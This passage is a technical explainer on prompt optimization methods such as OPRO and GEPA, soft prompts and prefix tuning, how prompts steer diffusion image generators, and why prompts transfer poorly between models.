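Here qᵢ is one of N sample questions, aᵢ is its correct answer, and argmax selects the prompt P that gives the largest average. The sample represents the questions the prompt will be used for later.

There are too many possible prompts to try them all. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Practical optimizers therefore look for a good prompt, without guaranteeing that it is the best.

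### One run of OPRO

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, had a language model do the searching. Their method is called OPRO, for "optimization by prompting". In the best-known run, an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2-L wrote instructions for the base version, which had to solve math word problems from GSM8K. The search started with "Let's solve the problem" and repeated four steps:

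1. Propose. The writing model receives the 20 best instructions so far, with their scores in ascending order, and three sample problems. It writes eight new instructions.
2. Score. The base model solves about 260 training problems with each new instruction placed at the start of its answer.
3. Keep. Software adds the new instructions and their scores to the list and keeps the top 20.
4. Revise. The writing model receives the updated list and tries again.

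A full run of 200 steps tests up to 1,600 instructions, which requires roughly 420,000 answers. Most of the improvement came early. Accuracy on the training problems started at 60.5%, then rose to 71.3% at step 4 with "Let's break it down!" and to 78.2% at step 6 with "Let's do the math!" At step 107, the model wrote "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." This instruction scored 80.2% on the test problems, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction.

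The scores in the list were essential. When the writing model produced 50 instructions at once without seeing any results, none beat the starting one.

The words "take a deep breath" probably had little to do with the gain. Another run produced "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%. On 1,319 test problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the two instructions are effectively tied. The gain also depended on the model. For text-bison, an instruction-tuned model, the best instruction scored 68.5%, only about four points above "Let's think step by step".

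Similar instructions can score very differently, which makes the search harder. With the base model, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%, although it combines two instructions that each scored higher.

### GEPA and its successors

An OPRO score shows how often an instruction failed but not why. In GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the writing model receives the current prompt, a record of what happened on three examples, and written feedback such as a compiler's error message or a list of the documents that a search missed. It then rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same three examples, the software tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

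GEPA also differs in how it chooses which prompt to revise next. Suppose prompt A solves validation questions 1, 2 and 3, while prompt B solves only question 4. A has the higher average, but B contains something A lacks. GEPA keeps both and picks between them at random, favouring prompts that lead on more questions. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the software always revised the prompt with the best average.

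Across six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2, an earlier optimizer that also selects solved examples for the prompt, reached 58.7. The GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total. Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA on Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. GEPA averaged 54.9 after about 3,900 trial runs per task, compared with 48.9 after 24,000 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, at 38% to GEPA's 32%.

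The resulting prompts look much more like a briefing for a new colleague than "Take a deep breath" does. One task required a second search query after the first had answered part of a question. The original prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version was about a page long and included detailed guidance. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the second query should target the region. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a similar change on science and algebra questions, where GEPA's prompts moved from instructions on what to do towards guidance on how to do it, and roughly doubled in length.

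A stronger model can still benefit from such a search. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a prompt improved by hand gained two points, which was not statistically significant. Average response time also fell by 30%. Part of the accuracy gain came from instructions about the form of the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into exact matches. That part is useful to someone whose software needs that form, but it doesn't mean the model became better at mathematics. The result comes from a single optimization run, and another might find a better or worse prompt.

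GEPA uses most of its trial runs to check candidate prompts on the validation set. Newer variants, including *AdaGEPA* (2026) and *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), are designed to use trial runs more efficiently.

### The Star Trek prompt

Automatic search can select strange prompts. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) had three open models optimize their own prompts for GSM8K, a math benchmark. The best system prompt Llama 2 70B produced using 50 questions instructed the model to "plot a course through this turbulence", find the source of an anomaly, and begin its answer with "Captain's Log, Stardate". Battle and Gollapudi concluded that expressing a liking for Star Trek seemed to improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

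The researchers' figures give little support for this. The prompt scored 66% on the 50 questions used to find it, but 52% on 50 others, where the model scored 60% with no system prompt. That difference is only four questions, so the test doesn't establish that the prompt made the model worse either. The researchers also didn't test the same instructions without the Star Trek theme, which would have been the natural way to find out whether the theme mattered.

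They also compared optimized prompts with 60 combinations of encouraging phrases such as "This will be fun!" The best combination for Llama 2 70B scored 68% on the evaluation questions, which were used to pick it, but only 44% on the optimization questions. The best optimized prompt and the best combination each did much better on the questions used to pick them.

This is expected when choosing the best of many noisy scores. Suppose 60 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each is tested on its own random set of 50 questions. Each score has a standard error of about seven points, so the highest score will be about 76% on average, although no prompt is better than any other. Using the same questions for every prompt reduces the effect, because a hard set lowers all the scores together, but doesn't eliminate it.

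The remedy is to test the winning prompt on questions not used in the search. Yang and colleagues found that OPRO's training scores were often 5% to 20% higher than its test scores. The evidence for "Take a deep breath" is much stronger than for the Star Trek prompt, because its lead of 8.4 points was measured on 1,319 separate test problems. It also beat "Let's think step by step" by more than nine points on each of two other math problem sets.

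Even test scores can be slightly too high if researchers use them to choose what to report. Yang and colleagues listed the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. Shi and colleagues selected several prompts on validation questions, then reported the best test result among them. The bias is small with a large test set, but it could account for much of a reported gain with only a few dozen questions.

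Long prompts are more likely to fit the sample by luck, since each added token multiplies the number of possible prompts. Yu and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to rule this out grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The additions were organized as lessons from particular tasks, and some details appeared to come directly from the tuning tasks. The paper links this to negative transfer, in which tuning on some tasks hurts performance on others.

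Shi and colleagues designed GRACE to prevent this by shortening the prompt. After five rejected revisions in a row, a model merges repeated points and replaces specific details with more general advice, and the search continues from the shortened prompt. GRACE averaged 94.1% on five hard reasoning tasks, compared with 85.5% for OPRO, and tested fewer than 80 prompts instead of about 300.

### Soft prompts and prefix tuning

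A language model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. A soft prompt supplies such vectors directly. If E(x) is the embedding of token x, the network receives

text prompt: E(w₁), …, E(wₖ), E(x₁), …, E(xₙ)
soft prompt: s₁, …, sₖ, E(x₁), …, E(xₙ)

where w₁ to wₖ are the words of the prompt, x₁ to xₙ are the user's input, and s₁ to sₖ are learned vectors. Training adjusts only these vectors, so as to maximize

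∑ⱼ log p(yⱼ | s₁, …, sₖ, x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

which is the log probability of the correct output y. Because vectors can change by tiny amounts, software can calculate which small adjustment would help most, instead of guessing at new wordings. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their best models.

Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), supplies learned vectors at every layer. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), it came close to full fine-tuning on text-generation tasks while training only 0.1% as many parameters. Longer prefixes improved results up to 200 positions for summarization and 10 for turning tables into text.

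Prompts made of vectors can produce more different outputs than prompts made of words. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single vector instead, they found at least 46,812. They also proved that one can build a transformer in which choosing a single vector is enough to produce any possible output of a given length.

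### What a prefix cannot do

That proof concerns a network designed for the purpose. In a network that already exists, a prefix has less control. Each attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, in shares that add up to one. If a prefix takes a share λ, then within that layer

new share of a token = (1 − λ) × old share
new output = (1 − λ) × old output + λ × prefix's output

A prefix can reduce the attention that an attention head gives to the words of a question, but it cannot change the ratio between them. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another. If a prefix takes half the attention, the words get 30% and 20%, so the head still gives more attention to the first. Fine-tuning can change the ratio because it changes the weights that determine it. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills that a model already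 has, but cannot teach it a task that needs new patterns of attention. The same limit applies to ordinary text prompts, since they are also prefixes.

The limit is weaker across a whole network. As *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, a prefix in one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, where the ratios can then differ. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns significantly in experiments, and argues that prefix tuning performs badly because of some other weakness. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a change, because a prefix that receives half the attention alters the pattern a lot even if every ratio stays the same.

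Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treated the prompt as evidence and found a different limit. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with the coin's bias varying at random between sequences. An ideal predictor estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). If the prompt contains six invented flips to prepare it for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the closest possible estimate is 2/8, or 25%, from one head and five tails. A soft prompt of six vectors did better than any six flips.

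However, no prefix could fully prepare the network for a coin that was equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. A prefix of three heads and three tails suggests a fair coin, but this coin is always biased. Adding more flips only narrows the network's estimate to a single bias. Fine-tuning succeeded because it could change how the network updates its predictions after each flip.

Soft prompts could also make untrained transformers predict coin flips well. An untrained network has not learned any kind of sequence, so these prompts cannot have worked by indicating which kind to predict. They relied on whatever calculations the random weights happened to perform.

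### Text prompts that people cannot read

Some text prompts also work without making sense to a reader. In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin, Razeghi and colleagues used gradients to choose prompt tokens for models trained to fill in blanks. One of their prompts for classifying film reviews added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and a blank after the review. With prompts like this, RoBERTa, a 2019 model, classified about 91% of reviews correctly without fine-tuning.

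One can translate a soft prompt into text by replacing each vector with the nearest word. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that even a readable translation can mislead. They trained soft prompts that solved one task but translated into an arbitrary text, such as the description of a different task. The accuracy of these prompts stayed within about 2% of that of the best soft prompts of the same length.

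Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Have Evil Twins*, had a model write continuations of an ordinary prompt, then searched for another string of tokens that made the same continuations as likely as possible. For many prompts they found an "evil twin", a string that looks like gibberish but produces similar output, sometimes on other models too. People have reported that the image generator DALL-E 2 similarly appeared to attach meanings to nonsense words.

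These results show that a prompt can produce the intended output even if a person wouldn't read it as a request for that output. They don't show that models process ordinary sentences as if they were gibberish. The searches selected strings for a certain effect, and among 10⁴⁷ possibilities some are likely to have it in unusual ways, though a string picked at random would almost never work.

Some of the strings may also have more meaning than they appear to. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewrote ordinary text as strings that people could not follow and found that models could still use the information in them. Their analysis suggests that the models ignored much of the noise and inferred the meaning from the remaining words. People can also do this with garbled text, but only when it is far less garbled.

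OPRO and GEPA produce readable prompts because a language model writes the candidates. The scoring does not reward prompts for making sense, so a readable prompt can score best for reasons unrelated to its apparent meaning. One way to check is to remove or replace the part that seems to matter and test again. The score for "Break this down." happened to provide such a test for "Take a deep breath", because it came from a prompt without that phrase.

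## How a text prompt steers an image model

A language model continues its prompt with more text, whereas an image generator has to turn text into a picture. Its text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which the rest of the generator uses while making the picture. Many of the best-known generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The way the prompt enters this process helps explain why people who used early diffusion models learned to end their prompts with phrases such as "trending on ArtStation", and why asking for a scene with no elephant could produce an elephant.

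### From noise to a picture

Training a diffusion model starts with pictures and their captions. Software adds a little random noise to a picture, then a little more, until nothing recognisable remains. Each step changes every value x in the picture according to

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) × xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ × random noise

where βₜ sets how much noise the step adds. If βₜ is 0.02 and the value is 0.8, the step shrinks the value to about 0.79 and adds a random number with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The network receives a noisy picture with its caption and learns to predict the noise.

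Generating a picture reverses this. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a programming notebook about the open image generator Stable Diffusion, uses the prompt "A watercolor painting of an otter". The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token.
2. Software fills a grid with random noise. A number called the seed determines the noise, so the same seed gives the same starting grid.
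3. The network receives the grid and the prompt's vectors and predicts the noise in the grid.
4. Software removes part of the predicted noise and returns to the third step, for 30 rounds in this case.
5. A decoder turns the finished grid into a picture 512 pixels high. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which saves computing power.)

Unlike a language model, which adds one token at a time and cannot change earlier ones, a diffusion model revises the whole picture in every round. The prompt influences each revision.

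### How words reach parts of the picture

The prompt's vectors enter the network through cross-attention, which lets each region of the picture draw on some words more than others. For each region, the network computes a vector called a query. For each token of the prompt, it computes a key and a value. Then

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)
output = weights × V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Suppose that only the words "bear" and "bird" matter, and that their scores for one region are 2 and 0 before the softmax. The weights are then about 0.88 and 0.12, so the region mostly receives information about the bear.

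In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) looked at these weights in Imagen, a Google image generator. Pixels that became part of a bear had high weights for the word "bear", and the layout of the picture was already visible in the weights from the early rounds.

They also showed that the weights help determine the layout. They generated a picture of a lemon cake, then changed the prompt to another kind of cake and kept the same seed. The new picture had a completely different composition. When they reused the weights from the lemon cake, the new cake kept the old composition. But reusing the weights in every round could preserve too much of the original picture, as when an attempt to turn a bicycle into a car still produced a bicycle.

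This explains why small edits to a prompt could be frustrating. Adding "white" before "dog" often changed the dog's shape as well as its colour, because the new word altered the weights from the first round onwards. An illustrator asked for the same dog in white would normally change only the colour. Hertz and colleagues could also make a ball more or less fluffy by multiplying the weights for "fluffy" by a number between −2 and 2, which gives finer control than rewording the prompt.

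### The guidance scale

A diffusion model that simply follows its caption-based predictions tends to produce pictures that match the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained one network to predict noise both with and without a description of the picture. During generation, software runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

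e = e_uncond + w(e_cond − e_uncond)

Here e_cond is the noise predicted with the prompt, e_uncond is the noise predicted with an empty one, and w is the guidance scale. Take a single value in the grid for which the two predictions are 0.5 and 0.2. At w = 0 the result is 0.2, and the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 it is 0.5, the ordinary prediction. At w = 7.5, the setting in the otter example, it is

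0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45

which is almost five times the ordinary prediction. According to *Generative Models* (2026), DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted the method.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what this does to the picture. In an idealised version, guidance samples pictures in proportion to

p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)ʷ

Suppose two pictures are equally common, but people would be twice as likely to give the first one this caption. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the model would produce the first picture twice as often as the second. At w = 7.5, it would do so 2⁷·⁵, or about 181, times as often. Real samplers follow this formula only approximately, but it shows why a high guidance scale favours unmistakable examples of whatever the prompt describes. A high scale also makes the pictures less varied, much as sampling with less randomness makes a language model's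 outputs more alike.

### Negative prompts

Guidance also makes it possible to tell a model what to leave out. A negative prompt is a second piece of text, entered in its own field, that takes the place of the empty prompt in the formula:

e = e_neg + w(e_pos − e_neg)

Suppose the prediction for "a portrait of a woman" is 0.5 and the prediction for the negative prompt "glasses" is 0.6. With w = 7.5, the result is 0.6 + 7.5 × (−0.1) = −0.15. The formula moves the value away from the prediction for "glasses" and past 0.5. Where the two predictions are equal, the formula leaves the value unchanged.

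Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, examined when a negative prompt takes effect in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 rounds per picture. The attention weights for "glasses" settled on the woman's head within the first four rounds when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but only in the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The predictions for the two prompts start from the same noisy grid and are combined only in the subtraction, so the network cannot locate the glasses to remove until a face has begun to form. Across ten pairs of prompts with ten seeds each, negative nouns had their strongest effect at around the fifth round, while the effect of adjectives levelled off at around the tenth.

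A negative prompt can create the object it is meant to remove. In one example, Ban and colleagues applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three rounds, and the woman in the finished picture wore glasses, though she had none when they used no negative prompt. Their explanation is that subtracting an object's outline from a plain background still leaves an outline, which later rounds then fill in. When they applied the negative prompt only in the middle of the process, it removed objects more cleanly and changed the background less.

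### Why "trending on ArtStation" worked

Early image models learned from pictures on the web and their accompanying text. ArtStation is a site where professional artists show their work, and Unreal Engine is software for making video games. Pictures whose captions mentioned either one tended to be polished and detailed. Adding "trending on ArtStation" to a prompt therefore moved the output towards pictures of that kind, and guidance amplified the effect. Such phrases acted more as labels than as requests, since the generator did not look up what was popular on ArtStation or render anything in Unreal Engine.

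Oppenlaender (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, puts the skill this way: a prompt writer has to imagine the picture as if it already existed on the web, and guess how people there would have described it. After three months of following artists on Twitter and making 885 images with an early generator called VQGAN-CLIP, Oppenlaender sorted what people put in their prompts into six types:

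| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject term | Says what to show | "an old car in a meadow" |
| Style modifier | Sets a style or medium | "oil painting", "by Francisco Goya" |
| Image prompt | Supplies a subject or style as a picture | A link to an image |
| Quality booster | Raises quality and detail | "award-winning", "rendered in Unreal Engine" |
| Repeating term | Strengthens a subject or style | "space whale. a whale in space" |
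| Magic term | Adds surprise | "control the soul" |

The types overlap. For example, many people added "by Greg Rutkowski", the name of a contemporary illustrator, because it made pictures more detailed, whether or not they wanted his style. Long strings of boosters could make the subject harder to control.

Some of Oppenlaender's observations fit the label explanation well. The painter Zdzisław Beksiński had a recognisable style but never titled his works, so little text connected his pictures with their subjects. Early generators struggled to show a chosen subject when a prompt also asked for his style. The word "love" in a prompt tended to produce heart-shaped objects, presumably because hearts often accompany the word. Users could remove the hearts by giving "heart" a negative weight.

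"Award-winning" is a normal caption for a picture that has won an award, but an illustrator given the phrase in a brief could not act on it. This is the same idea as treating a text prompt as evidence about its source, and the case for it is arguably better here than for telling a chatbot that it is an expert. Oppenlaender recorded what practitioners did and believed, but did not compare pictures with and without each booster under controlled conditions, so the study does not show how much any of them helped.

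### Colours, positions and counts

Users of early generators often got the right things in the wrong arrangement. GenEval, a widely used test of this, has 553 prompts, which *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) divides into six tasks. They range from showing a single object to showing two objects in different colours, a task known as attribute binding. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which introduced an open model of that name, gives scores for each task, where 1 is perfect:

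| Task | GPT Image 1, high quality | Nucleus-Image |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Colour of one object | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Position | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Attribute binding | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Attribute binding, such as giving each of two objects its specified colour, is harder than the models' accuracy on objects and colours separately would suggest. If GPT Image 1 drew two objects correctly 92% of the time, and independently got each colour right 92% of the time, it would succeed on 0.92³, or about 78%, of these prompts. It scored 61%. The same calculation for Nucleus-Image gives about 80%, but it scored 71%. Putting colours on the wrong objects could explain the gap.

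Cross-attention is a likely reason. It links image regions to words, but nothing in the formula requires the region that draws on "cube" to draw also on the "red" before "cube". Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, collected related failures from DALL-E 2. One word could change the properties of two different objects, or could appear as an object and also alter another. A noun with two meanings could produce both at once, so a prompt about a bat might yield an animal and a piece of sports equipment. Rassin and colleagues point out that people interpreting a sentence normally give each word a single role.

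The text encoder can also lose information before cross-attention begins. DALL-E 2 used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can usually pick the right caption from a batch using only the words each one contains, because two captions in a batch rarely have the same words in a different order. Training therefore does little to make the encoder record word order. An encoder that ignored order completely would give "a red cube on a blue ball" and "a blue cube on a red ball" the same vectors, so the generator could not distinguish the two prompts.

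Imagen used a large language model as its encoder instead. The Decoder, a technology news site, credits this choice with a better grasp of language. But a better encoder is not enough by itself to make a model place objects correctly. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 Dev each combine CLIP with a language model, and they scored only 0.34 and 0.22 on GenEval's position task.

GenEval's counting prompts include only a few objects, so its scores are weak evidence of whether a model could draw 35. Even leading models fail most of the time on harder prompts about quantities and precise measurements.

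### "No elephant"

If an image model treats its prompt as a label, it should have trouble with negation. Captions rarely list what a picture lacks, so in the training data the word "elephant" nearly always accompanies an elephant. In a prompt for a room with no elephant, "elephant" is therefore a strong clue that the picture should contain one, and "no" is only a weak clue that it shouldn't. A chatbot can also mishandle a negated instruction, but it has learned from many examples of people asking for things to be left out.

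A negative prompt avoids the problem because the encoder only has to recognise "elephant", without a "no", and the formula does the subtracting. Some current models don't have a negative prompt field. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, advises users in *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?* (2026) to describe what they want to see, for example "empty street" instead of "no people". Google Cloud gives nearly the same advice for Google's image models.

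Models that follow instructions better may no longer need this workaround. Nano Banana 2, a Google model from 2026, also has no separate field for negative prompts. Runware, a company that sells access to image models, added "Negative prompt: people, crowds, tourists" to the end of a prompt for a photograph of the Trevi Fountain, and the crowd disappeared. Runware chose this one pair of pictures, so it shows that a written exclusion can work but not how often it does.

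### The dispute over a hidden vocabulary

In 2022, DALL-E 2 usually produced gibberish when a prompt asked for writing in a picture. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, argued that the gibberish had meaning. They asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used words from the picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Another string produced insects, and when they joined it to the bird phrase with the word "eating", some pictures showed birds eating insects.

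Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried to repeat the experiment and disagreed with its conclusion. In one of the original examples, a prompt for two whales talking about food had produced gibberish subtitles, which produced pictures of seafood when used as a prompt. According to IFLScience, Hilton got the words "Evve waeles" from the same whale prompt and considered them either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". Adding "3D render" to some of the other phrases changed the images they produced, but Hilton conceded that the bird phrase returned birds every time.

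Daras and Dimakis had already reported some of these limits. The insect phrase produced insects in only about half of the pictures, and even the bird phrase sometimes gave flying insects when they asked for a different style. They also wrote that finding reliable phrases took a lot of experimentation. The successes may be more or less surprising depending on how many strings failed, which is hard to judge without a count. Automatic searches for prompts have the same problem.

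An article in The Conversation suggests a more ordinary source for the bird phrase. "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name of a family of birds, and the encoder splits unfamiliar words into shorter tokens, some of which may have appeared in such names in its training data. DALL-E 2 also could not reply that a prompt made no sense, so it produced a picture of something for every string. The article says neither point explains everything, since removing single letters from the gibberish changed the pictures in specific ways.

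Daras and Dimakis themselves suspected that the encoder gives the bird phrase a vector close to the one for "bird". If so, the phrase is similar to the unreadable text prompts that software has found for language models, and no hidden language is needed to explain it. The evidence suggests that a few odd strings have fairly stable effects, one of them very stable. But most of them did not keep their meanings and combine predictably, as words in a vocabulary would. Such strings are still a practical concern, because a filter that searches prompts for forbidden words would miss a gibberish string with the same effect.

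### Better captions and rewritten prompts

If prompts work as captions, training a model on better captions is one way to improve its response to prompts. The text beside a picture on the web is often short and doesn't describe what the picture shows. A photograph of a brown dog to the left of a blue umbrella might have the caption "Summer at last!", which doesn't help a model learn what "brown", "blue" or "left" means. For DALL-E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed descriptions of the training pictures and used them in place of most of the original captions.

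This creates a new mismatch, because users write short prompts for a model trained on long descriptions. OpenAI addressed this by having a language model expand each prompt into a longer description, which the image model receives instead of the user's text. Training on long descriptions should also make old quality boosters less useful, because a description of what is visible in a picture would rarely mention ArtStation.

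Later systems brought language models closer to the image generator. FLUX.2 joins an image generator to a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters, according to the technology blogger Joshua Berkowitz. Google's Nano Banana models are versions of Gemini, which can produce both text and pictures. Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation best practices* advises users to write "create an image of", because the model might otherwise reply in text. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes how the company's language models can call an image generator as a tool and edit a picture over several turns.

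OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a parameter called "complexity" that controls how much the model plans before it draws. OpenAI tried its three levels on a prompt for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating in a stadium. At the low and medium levels, a large banner stood in front of the team. At the high level, the banner was in the stands, with the players in the foreground. The guide shows only one picture per level, so some of the difference may be chance. It also notes that the setting may matter little when a prompt already specifies the layout.

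### How well current models follow difficult prompts

The best GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90, which leaves little room to compare leading models. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) therefore wrote 801 prompts meant to be as hard as possible but still easy to check. They include prompts for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun and for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131.

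Software first checks simple things about each picture, such as whether it shows dice, and a failed check means a score of zero. For most of the hard questions, a vision model marks the relevant objects on the picture, and a program counts or measures the marks. The results matched people's judgements on 95.3% of 365 questions. On a set of hard questions that needed these marks, they matched on 91.5%, compared with 68.4% when the vision model answered without marks.

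The table shows the percentage of pictures that met every requirement, overall and in four of the nine areas. "Hidden calculation" covers prompts, such as the one about dice, that require the model to work something out before drawing.

| System | Overall | Written text | Quantity and precision | Hidden calculation | Spatial and 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
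| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 18.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 41.5 | 17.1 | 38.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 62.2 | 24.3 | 55.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 65.4 | 40.8 | 58.4 | 26.7 |

Rewriting the prompt more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score, although the image model stayed the same. With the dice, for example, a language model can work out that sixteen sixes and seven fives make 131 and put that in the prompt. The image model still has to draw the right number of each face, but it no longer has to do the arithmetic. Text in the images also improved a lot, perhaps because the rewriting model can compose the exact words in advance.

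Rewriting a prompt cannot give an image model a skill it lacks. The score for spatial and 3D prompts fell from 18.4 to 12.5 after rewriting, and a more lenient score that counts partial success hardly changed. The choice of rewriter also matters. PromptEnhancer, a model built to rewrite image prompts, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1.

GPT-6 Astra did best without an image generator. It wrote a web page whose code draws the picture, which makes it easy to place exactly 35 objects. The pictures were less attractive, averaging 4.61 out of 10 for appearance, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

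The low scores partly reflect the choice of prompts, and Hu and colleagues say the scores do not represent performance on easy prompts. Comparisons between systems are also approximate, because the software drops a picture from the score when the vision model cannot mark the objects reliably, and it drops more pictures from weaker image models. OpenAI has since released GPT-Image-2.6, which the test does not include.

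### Which old tricks remain

Developers' guides now read more like advice on briefing an illustrator than lists of keywords. Google's basic rule in *How to prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Generation for the best results* is "Describe the scene, don't just list keywords." OpenAI writes that the same request can be expressed in paragraphs, tags or structured data, and recommends whichever format is easiest to maintain. It also suggests putting any wording for the picture in quotation marks and spelling out unusual names letter by letter, which would not have helped with DALL-E 2 because it rendered text poorly.

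Other prompting habits have survived. Black Forest Labs reports in its *Prompting Guide* for FLUX.2 that the model gives more weight to what comes first, so the prompt should open with the main subject. It also recommends naming a camera and lens, because "Shot on Fujifilm X-T5, 35mm f/1.4" looks more authentic than "professional photo". Because the model has no camera, these details are still labels like "ArtStation", though more precise. OpenAI likewise treats camera specifications as cues for appearance and does not promise to simulate the lens exactly. For a picture of a mobile app, it advises against the language of concept art, which tends to produce what looks like a design sketch instead of a finished product.

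The guides differ most on exclusions. OpenAI tells users to state them plainly, as in "no watermarks" or "no extra text", while Google and Black Forest Labs prefer describing what the image should contain. A user who moves a prompt from one company's model to another's may therefore have to rewrite that part.

Editing has improved considerably since the days when changing one word of a prompt could replace the whole picture. Users can now ask GPT-Image-2.6 to change one thing and list what must stay the same, or circle the object they want changed. In OpenAI's example, given a picture with a striped vase circled in red, the model turned the vase cobalt blue, kept the dried stems in it and removed the circle. OpenAI still advises users to compare the rest of the picture with the original and, if part of it must stay identical pixel for pixel, to paste the edited area back into the original.

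## Why a prompt that works on one model may fail on another

Like image generators, language models can need different prompts for the same task. A prompt that works on one language model may fail on another if the two differ in how their software turns prompts into tokens, what text they learned from, how their developers trained them to follow instructions, how they behave by default, or how much they reason before answering.

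### Different tokens and templates

Different models may use different tokens for the same answer. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, allowed for this when they asked eleven models true-or-false questions about short passages. To measure how likely a model was to answer "true", they added up the probabilities of nine tokens, which covered three capitalizations of the word, each with no prefix, a leading space or a leading underscore. If a developer's software checks only one of these tokens, a prompt may seem to fail on a new model that gives the same answer with a different token.

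The template can also change while the developer's text stays the same. OpenAI's interface has a separate field for instructions, and according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, models from GPT-6.2 onwards receive its contents after the rest of the input. The same request can therefore produce a prompt in a different order on another model, and an instruction's position sometimes affects whether a model follows it. OpenAI advises developers to put standing instructions in a message at the start instead, though the reason it gives is that the system can then store and reuse them.

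### Training and instruction tuning

Because models are trained on different text, a phrase that strongly steers one model's output may only weakly steer another's. For example, "Trending on ArtStation" would have little effect on an image generator whose training captions never included those words.

Even models that give the same answers may rely on different parts of the prompt. Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much each deletion shifted a model's preference between "true" and "false". They compared models using r², which is 1 when one model's numbers predict another's perfectly and 0 when they don't help at all. For a typical pair of models, r² was 0.72 for the preferences themselves, 0.45 for the effects of deleting a sentence, and 0.17 for single words. Some of the agreement on preferences arose because both models often got the right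 answer. Among questions whose answer was "true", the figures for preferences and sentence deletions were much closer, at 0.50 and 0.43.

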